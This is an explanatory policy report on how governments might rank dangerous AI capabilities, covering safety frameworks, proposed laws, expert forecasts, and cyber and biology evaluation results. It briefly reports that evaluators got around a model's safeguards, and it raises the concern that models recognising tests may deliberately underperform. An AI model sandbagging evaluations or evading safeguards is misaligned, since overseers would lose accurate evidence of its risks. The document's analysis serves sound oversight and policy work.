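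The existing framework didn't specify safeguards for the critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until the company had specified suitable ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap and noted that cyberattack was the only category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

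Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar change of emphasis the basis for legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, lists its five principles:

1. Mandatory risk assessments, including before training and internal use.
2. Independent testing and audits, with regulators able to block a model.
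3. Outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
4. Limits on recursive self-improvement.
5. Measures to control the pace of development.

Amodei still worries about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but his last two principles would limit AI development itself, much as OpenAI's proposed limit on prediction loss would. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

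Voluntary delays leave the decision with the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows why this worries critics. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer said outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, though it didn't claim the model was dangerous.

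The Frontier Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give the US government more control. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes three tiers of duties:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also follow a published safety framework, pass a yearly independent audit and publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
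| Very large | Also hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other part of the federal government, including the president, could do so. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn was a variation on the Frontier Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi calls the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't convinced that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

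The Frontier Act would override fewer state laws, only those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would affect much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave room for state laws on hiring or companion chatbots. Several analysts objected to the timing because the state rules would stop applying before the federal ones were in place.

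## Which capabilities forecasters put first

Official lists group capabilities by the harm they could cause. Forecasters estimate the probability and timing of many of the same capabilities, and there are three ways to infer which ones they think matter most. Researchers can ask experts directly what concerns them. The milestones forecasters choose to predict also give a hint. In a conditional forecast, forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is, then estimate it again assuming a particular capability has arrived.

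Only the conditional forecast measures a capability's importance. If $Y$ is an outcome, such as a deadly epidemic, and $C$ is a capability, such as expert skill in virology, the importance of $C$ for $Y$ is

$$P(Y\mid C)-P(Y\mid\text{not }C)$$

A survey answer can mix together how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how often the respondent has read about it. Milestone forecasts are even less informative about which capabilities matter, because forecasters need milestones that people can easily check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers forecast when AI would build a payment website from scratch and when it would write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. Their combined forecasts gave each at least a 50% chance by 2028, but the song's forecast date doesn't indicate how much that capability would matter.

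### What experts say concerns them

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, according to *Don't Panic Yet*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, contains the newest results, from a survey answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that false information again came first, at 83%, followed by manipulation at 77%. The share was between 69% and 72% for inequality, authoritarian control, and dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

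These answers are hard to reconcile with the fact that about half of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Multiplying probability by severity would put that risk far above false information. The time frame may explain part of the difference, because the concern question covers thirty years and the general question about extinction has no deadline. Respondents' familiarity with deepfakes may explain another part.

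The survey also lets respondents give every scenario a high rating for concern. In 2023, each of the eleven scenarios was a substantial or extreme concern for at least a third of respondents, according to AI Impacts.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants see each other's reasons between rounds and can revise their answers. When asked for their top three concerns among 24 risks, 26.8% of the experts picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked the concentration of power, and 22.1% picked disinformation. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the most-picked risk got only about twice the support expected by chance.

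The experts also rated how severe the risks in their own fields would be over five years, which produced a different order. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity. The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from each, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, varied more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The order changed again when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards. The estimated chance for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm was still at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities.

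Experts' own fields also seem to shape how they rank capabilities. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports on a WIRED article in which the safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf warns about AI in nuclear operations, the biologist Steph Guerra about pathogens, and Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project about jobs. Each could be right about their own subject without knowing how it compares with the others.

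### Why some forecasters put coding and AI research first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts automated coding and AI research first because they would speed up work on every other capability. The automated coder, an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company, is central to its forecasts.

Suppose a dangerous biological skill is six years away at today's pace, and automated coding doubles the pace of research after two years. The remaining four years of progress then take two, so the skill arrives after four years. Every other capability that depends on AI research would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for all of them. The argument is weaker if research runs into bottlenecks that coding can't remove, and the size of the speed-up remains uncertain after METR's work at Anthropic.

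The group relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which, despite their flaws, it considers the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human three years. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

That change affects the date much less than the assumed growth rate does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, although Naam puts it at about four hours. If a year's work is 2,000 hours, reaching one year takes another 9.3 doublings and reaching three years takes 10.9. At METR's latest rate for 50% horizons, one doubling every 3.6 months, the lower requirement would bring the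 milestone forward by about six months, from August to March 2029. At one doubling every seven months, models wouldn't meet even the lower requirement until autumn 2031. All these dates extrapolate far beyond any task METR has timed.

### The biological risk forecast

The clearest example of conditional forecasting is a 2025 study of biological risk, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then repeated the question under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. One assumption was that a model tested in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities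 Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA companies screen customers and orders. The experts expected these to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza capability adds, or about 90%. Their 0.4% figure applies only to the influenza case, so subtracting it from the 1.5% for the virology test would be invalid.

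The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% looks like a fivefold increase, but the baseline already includes some chance that the capability arrives. Suppose one forecaster holds both views and gives the capability a 10% chance. If $x$ is the risk without it, then

$$0.3\%=0.1\times1.5\%+0.9\,x$$

which makes $x$ about 0.17%. For this forecaster, the capability raises the risk ninefold.

The increase may also be too large. A forecaster who learns that a model passed the test years earlier than expected also learns that AI in general is improving faster than expected, so part of the extra risk may come from other abilities. Several other assumptions raised the forecast by a similar amount. This would happen if each implied much the same about general AI progress, though the capabilities might also be equally dangerous. The study is therefore good evidence that experts take biological capabilities seriously,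 but not for ranking one biological skill above another. To do that, the Institute could ask forecasters for the risk at a fixed level of general capability, with and without the skill.

Probabilities also leave out the size of the disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and in which a study of how an attack might be carried out also finds significant uplift. The annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the assumed death toll as on the probability.

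Most participants in the Institute's study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them.

The conditional forecast implies that the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%, but Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters at least four months after the o3 result and got a median of 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. These were different forecasters, and their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters were less alarmed by a model passing a written test once it had happened.

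### Slow progress against rapid progress

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry since June 2025. The panel includes superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In May and June 2026, the panel made conditional forecasts for two worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

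| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely over the longer periods and more than twelve times as likely by 2030, but it raises cybercrime losses by only about half. Cybercrime is growing quickly anyway. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five years of losses at that level would exceed the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic.

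These forecasts show which outcomes depend most on AI progress, but they can't rank capabilities because the rapid world has all of them at once. The panel was more specific about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, although biological and chemical weapons are on every official list. The low threshold probably explains much of the difference, since a power grid failure could kill 50 people but is very unlikely to kill a million.

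To use conditional forecasts in a ranking, policymakers also need to know how likely the condition is. The LEAP survey asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario fitted best, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but a reader pointed out that the survey hadn't asked for that probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

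### The case for ranking by adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations change slowly, which implies a different ranking. If adoption takes decades, the date when a model acquires a skill is a poor guide to when the skill affects anyone, and forecasters should put first the skills people will use most widely. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* partly reflects this view by scoring adoption separately in each scenario. The Institute's panel expects generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio.

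Some researchers share this emphasis. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October Cybernews poll in which most of the 103 respondents thought the main risks came from how people might use AI and from the effects of its spread. The online sample was small, so the poll shows only that some people hold this view. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also rated industries that use little AI, such as hotels and restaurants, as less vulnerable than finance.

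But slow adoption by firms doesn't hold criminals back. According to Mediafax, Kapoor himself thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage in the next few years because defences take time to adapt. A sudden gain in attack capability matters more when defenders adopt slowly.

Forecasters could test the adoption view by estimating cybercrime losses in four cases that combine fast or slow AI progress with fast or slow adoption. If the estimated losses were about the same under fast and slow progress, at either speed of adoption, then adoption would deserve most of the attention, at least for cybercrime.

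### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Only a few of these forecasts can be checked so far. The median expert has underestimated progress on benchmarks. The virology result came more than five years earlier than predicted. In April and May 2026, experts on the panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, but models would reach it in early 2027 even if horizons doubled only every seven months. The AI Futures Project also says that coding agents improved faster in early 2026 than it had expected.

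Forecasts of practical effects have erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specifically what share of each group would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
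| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. That raised their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate, whereas the earlier experts had raised theirs fivefold in response to a written test. The smaller increase is probably the better guide because laboratory results are much closer to the harm, although the two groups may have had different views.

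Forecast dates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

Errors like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose a government planning for 2026 to 2030 compares two capabilities. One already exists and adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk of a disaster. The other would add 1.2 points a year, the same increase as in the virology forecast, but forecasters don't expect it until the end of 2030. The existing capability therefore ranks first, because it adds about two points over the five years and the future one adds none. If the future one arrives at the start of 2026, it adds about six points and should rank first. But if its practical effect is also only a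 quarter of what forecasters expected, it adds 1.5 points and ranks second again.

Moving every forecast date forward would therefore correct only one of the two errors. A government can rely less on forecast dates by deciding in advance which results would make it act. For example, it could plan to tighten DNA screening as soon as 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks in a new laboratory trial. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected only 7% to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030, but the plan would still work if they were wrong.

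## Ranking the main capabilities for a policy decision

The official lists don't show which capability a government should work on first, and forecasts change with the wording of the question. A government with a limited budget still has to choose, so it can score the capabilities on the same criteria and then check how much the ranking depends on its own values.

### A procedure for ranking

1. Name the decision. "Which AI risks matter most?" is too vague to answer. The example below is a government that can fund one new team for 2027, to test models for one capability and prepare defences against it.
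2. List the candidates, including capabilities that matter mainly because many people use them.
3. Score each candidate from 1 to 5 on the seven criteria below, and write down the evidence for each score.
4. Choose weights for the criteria and add up the weighted scores.
5. Change the weights and the most doubtful scores, and see which ranks change.

| Criterion | What a score of 5 means |
|---|---|
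| Severity | The worst plausible event could kill thousands of people or do comparable harm |
| People exposed | The harm reaches tens of millions of people in an ordinary year |
| Marginal risk | AI adds a great deal to what people can do without it |
| Closeness | Models already have the ability |
| Short warning | Serious harm could follow the first clear signs within weeks |
| Hard to reverse | Nobody can undo the harm |
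| Policy tools | The government has measures that would clearly reduce the harm |

Severity covers the worst case and exposure covers an ordinary year. Keeping them apart stops a rare catastrophe from scoring high on both.

### Evidence on cyberattack

Several outside evaluators test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so these scores have better support than most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether their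 results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the newest results, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers GPT-5.5. A dash marks a missing result:

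| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Completed | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Never completed |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 runs |

Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only about four points apart on the ECI, so the jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven looks surprising. Long attacks can produce such jumps because one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts, while a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it in about 82%.

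Zero Energy no longer separates the best models. A model that succeeds in all twelve runs could have a true success rate as low as 78%, since a model with that rate would still complete all twelve about 5% of the time. The two Astra models' success rates could therefore differ noticeably without the range showing it. The models do differ in cost, with a median of $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

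The security company Irregular found a smaller but still large gain from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The top level can still measure improvement in future models. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for models.

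These results do not show that a criminal could use Astra to break into any company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error started them further inside the network than intended, though without login details. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do once someone has got into a network than of whether it can get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which makes the result more worrying for ordinary organisations.

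### Crossing OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that by Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI had classed it as Critical, a level Sol had not reached.

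OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users over the following days. The public version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but refuses more advanced requests. In November, the company introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model specialised for finding and fixing flaws, through a programme for approved defenders. As with Mythos Preview, defenders get the strongest version, while most attackers have to get around safeguards or use a weaker model.

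This arrangement depends on the safeguards and the vetting, and it makes public tests of the released product a poor guide to the underlying risk. AISI's results would be the relevant ones if someone stole the model or bypassed its restrictions.

### Evidence on biology and chemistry

OpenAI classes both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biological and chemical weapons. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this finding from the system card and notes that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and rose a little on its tests for the Critical level. He doubts that the models are Critical in biology but isn't sure.

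SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides an outside check. SecureBio delivered the final report 18 days after getting access to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on two others, so SecureBio saw no distinct increase in biological ability. These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge more than the help a customer would get.

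The outside test also improved the safeguards. On one set of high-risk requests, an early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters refused only about 2%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused all of them throughout the testing.

SecureBio's results fit OpenAI's classification but can't confirm it. The tests cover questions and computer work in biology, not chemistry, and they don't show whether a beginner could do more in a laboratory with a model's help. The novice laboratory trial tested that and found no clear benefit, but it used models from mid-2025. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested, and thezvi worries that models may deliberately underperform. If they do, a flat score in a future SecureBio round would be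 less reassuring.

### What a new model adds

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what attackers can already use. Suppose a criminal group would succeed in 2% of its attacks with ordinary tools and 10% with a new model, a gain of eight percentage points. If the group can already download a model that raises its success rate to 7%, the new one adds only three points. That would be a reason to worry less about releasing the new model, but the group is still more dangerous than it was with ordinary tools, and its victims need better defences.

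The baseline should therefore fit the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow one release should compare the model with what the same attackers can already get. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra is not measurably more successful than GPT-6 Astra, but each success costs about 60% less, which matters if attackers want to hit many targets. On SecureBio's biology tests, the gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra looks small.

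A government deciding which capability to prepare for should ask how much AI adds in total. The scores below therefore use a world without generative AI as their baseline, as Google DeepMind does.

### Why open-weight models leave less time to prepare

When only a few companies have a capability, they can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a faulty model. Once anyone can download a comparable model, these controls stop working, because users can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore the time defenders have before a capability spreads beyond its developers' control.

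That lag has shrunk in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimated it at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The open models were also much cheaper to run.

Defenders have less time to prepare than the full lag between closed and open-weight models, because somebody first has to discover what the closed model can do. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. An organisation that started preparing when it read the results would have one to four months.

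These dates are only illustrative. AISI warns that its comparison, which covers frontier progress up to February 2026, doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps needed much more computing power, open models may take longer to match them. But a government can't count on that delay, and preparing early costs less than preparing late. It should start preparing when a closed model reaches a dangerous level in testing, without waiting for an open model to catch up.

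### Scoring five candidates

The scores below illustrate how the procedure works, and a panel of specialists could reasonably change many of them. The last two rows give two sets of weights, one favouring rare, severe harm and the other favouring harm that reaches many people.

| Capability | Severity | People exposed | Marginal risk | Closeness | Short warning | Hard to reverse | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
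| Cyberattack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Automated AI research | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Automation of office work | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *Weight: severe harm* | 30% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| *Weight: breadth* | 10% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Cyberattack gets a 5 for closeness because of the range results, and a 3 for reversibility because organisations can restore their systems but can't get stolen data back. Biology gets a 3 for both closeness and marginal risk because the laboratory evidence is weak, even though the written scores are high. It gets a 4 for policy tools because experts in the biological risk forecast expected measures such as DNA screening to help a great deal.

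Automated AI research scores 5 for severity because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Its closeness is harder to judge. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI classes as High for self-improvement, but people still direct the research. It scores 2 for policy tools because most of this work happens inside companies, where governments have little access.

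Persuasion and office work reach the most people. The measured effects of persuasion mostly faded within months, so persuasion gets a low priority score for reversibility. Office work gets the lowest priority score for warning because job losses would show up in payroll data over months or years.

For cyberattack, the severe-harm total is

$$0.30(4)+0.05(4)+0.15(4)+0.10(5)+0.15(4)+0.20(3)+0.05(4)=3.90$$

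The same calculation for each candidate gives:

| Capability | Severe harm | Rank | Breadth | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 3.90 | 3 | 4.15 | 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | 4.10 | 1 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Automated AI research | 4.00 | 2 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 2.60 | 5 | 3.80 | 3 |
| Automation of office work | 2.75 | 4 | 3.85 | 2 |

Every rank changes, and biology falls from first to last.

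### Does the order survive?

The top three capabilities under the severe-harm weighting have scores too close to rank reliably. Raising cyberattack's severity rating from 4 to 5 would add 0.30 to its score and put it first. Under the breadth weighting, office work and persuasion are just as hard to rank against each other.

The gap between the two groups is more robust. With the severe-harm weights, cyberattack, biology and AI research all lead the other two by more than a point. Changing any single score by one point can't close that gap, because the largest weight is 30%.

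Most governments care about both kinds of harm, so it is worth mixing the weightings. If a share $w$ of the total comes from the severe-harm weights and the rest from the breadth weights, biology ties with cyberattack when

$$4.10w+2.75(1-w)=3.90w+4.15(1-w)$$

which gives $w=87.5\%$. AI research needs an even larger share, 92%, to catch cyberattack. With these scores, the government should therefore give its new team to cyberattack unless it cares almost entirely about rare, severe harm.

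Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Suppose a new trial showed that AI greatly helps novices in the laboratory, and the panel raised biology's scores for closeness and marginal risk from 3 to 5. Biology's severe-harm total would rise to 4.60, putting it clearly first, but its breadth total would rise to 3.45, still only fourth. People who rank biology low because it harms few people in an ordinary year disagree with the others about values, so laboratory results can't settle their disagreement.

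When scores are added together, a high score on one criterion can make up for a very low one on another, so a harm that no policy could reduce might still rank first. To check for this, the scores can be multiplied instead, with the weights as exponents, so that a low score lowers the result more. Multiplying does not change the order here under either weighting, though the top three under the severe-harm weights end up within about 0.02 of one another. If a candidate scores 1 for policy tools, the government should also ask whether the new team could do anything useful.

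The ranking determines where one new team should go, but not how to divide a whole budget, which depends on what each extra pound buys. If tighter DNA screening is cheap and works well, a government should do it even if biology comes last in its ranking.

### A discovery the tests did not cover

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages and stored data secret. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

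The statement didn't name the affected systems or the companies. In a separate notice, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several older methods but didn't say anyone had broken them. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

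A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in a paper Anthropic had published a few days earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers connected the two. The paper describes a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, and Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems. The NSA also left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The public therefore knows that companies found something serious enough for a government warning, but not what it was or how far-reaching it is.

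A cryptographic weakness would fit under "cyberattack" on most official lists. But AISI's ranges measure whether a model can move through a network, and Irregular's challenges measure whether it can find flaws in particular products. A model could do badly on both and still find a mathematical shortcut that weakens thousands of products at once.

Replacing cryptography across a government also takes years, whereas a company can often fix a software flaw within days. A US executive order from June gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies collect encrypted data and wait until they can read it. Upgrading later does not protect data they have already copied. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag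 SI risks to cryptography*, the three agencies also expect these AI abilities to reach criminals and foreign adversaries. If the lag is the same as the one measured for cyber skills, that could happen years before the migration ends.

Cryptography is hard to rank as a sixth candidate because the facts needed to score its marginal risk and closeness are missing, so each could be anything from 1 to 5. Suppose it gets 4 for severity and short warning, and 5 for people exposed, reversibility and policy tools, since post-quantum standards already exist. Its total would be between 3.55 and 4.55 under the severe-harm weights and between 3.45 and 4.85 under the breadth weights, and it could rank anywhere from first to fourth under either. Upgrading to those standards is sensible even at the low end, because quantum computers would eventually make it necessary.

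thezvi draws a broader lesson from the episode: AI will gain abilities that nobody had considered in advance, so any claim that it will do only a fixed list of things starts from a bad premise. He is right about forecasts. A government still needs a list to decide whom to hire, but it shouldn't spend its whole testing budget on that list.

### What general monitoring adds

General monitoring means looking for signs of new abilities without deciding beforehand what they will be. Broad measures such as the ECI, mathematics tests and prediction loss can show that a model has improved sharply. Such monitoring matters for cybersecurity too, because AISI thinks attack skills increasingly emerge from better programming and autonomy, without specific training.

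A jump on a broad measure should prompt a more specific question. When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September, a government could have asked which government systems depend on a mathematical problem staying hard, and cryptography would have been an obvious answer. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether asking then would have revealed their discoveries any sooner.

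The December warning came from private disclosures by the companies. A legal duty to report unexpected and dangerous discoveries would make such disclosures rely less on the companies' goodwill, provided the government had a secure way to receive them and specialists who could judge them quickly. Specialists in fields outside the usual list could also get early access to new models and test whatever worries them most. Most of these sessions would find nothing, so they would be easy to cut from a budget. A government could protect them by reserving a fixed share of its testing staff, perhaps a fifth, for abilities not on its list. It could also rescore the whole list whenever testers find something new.
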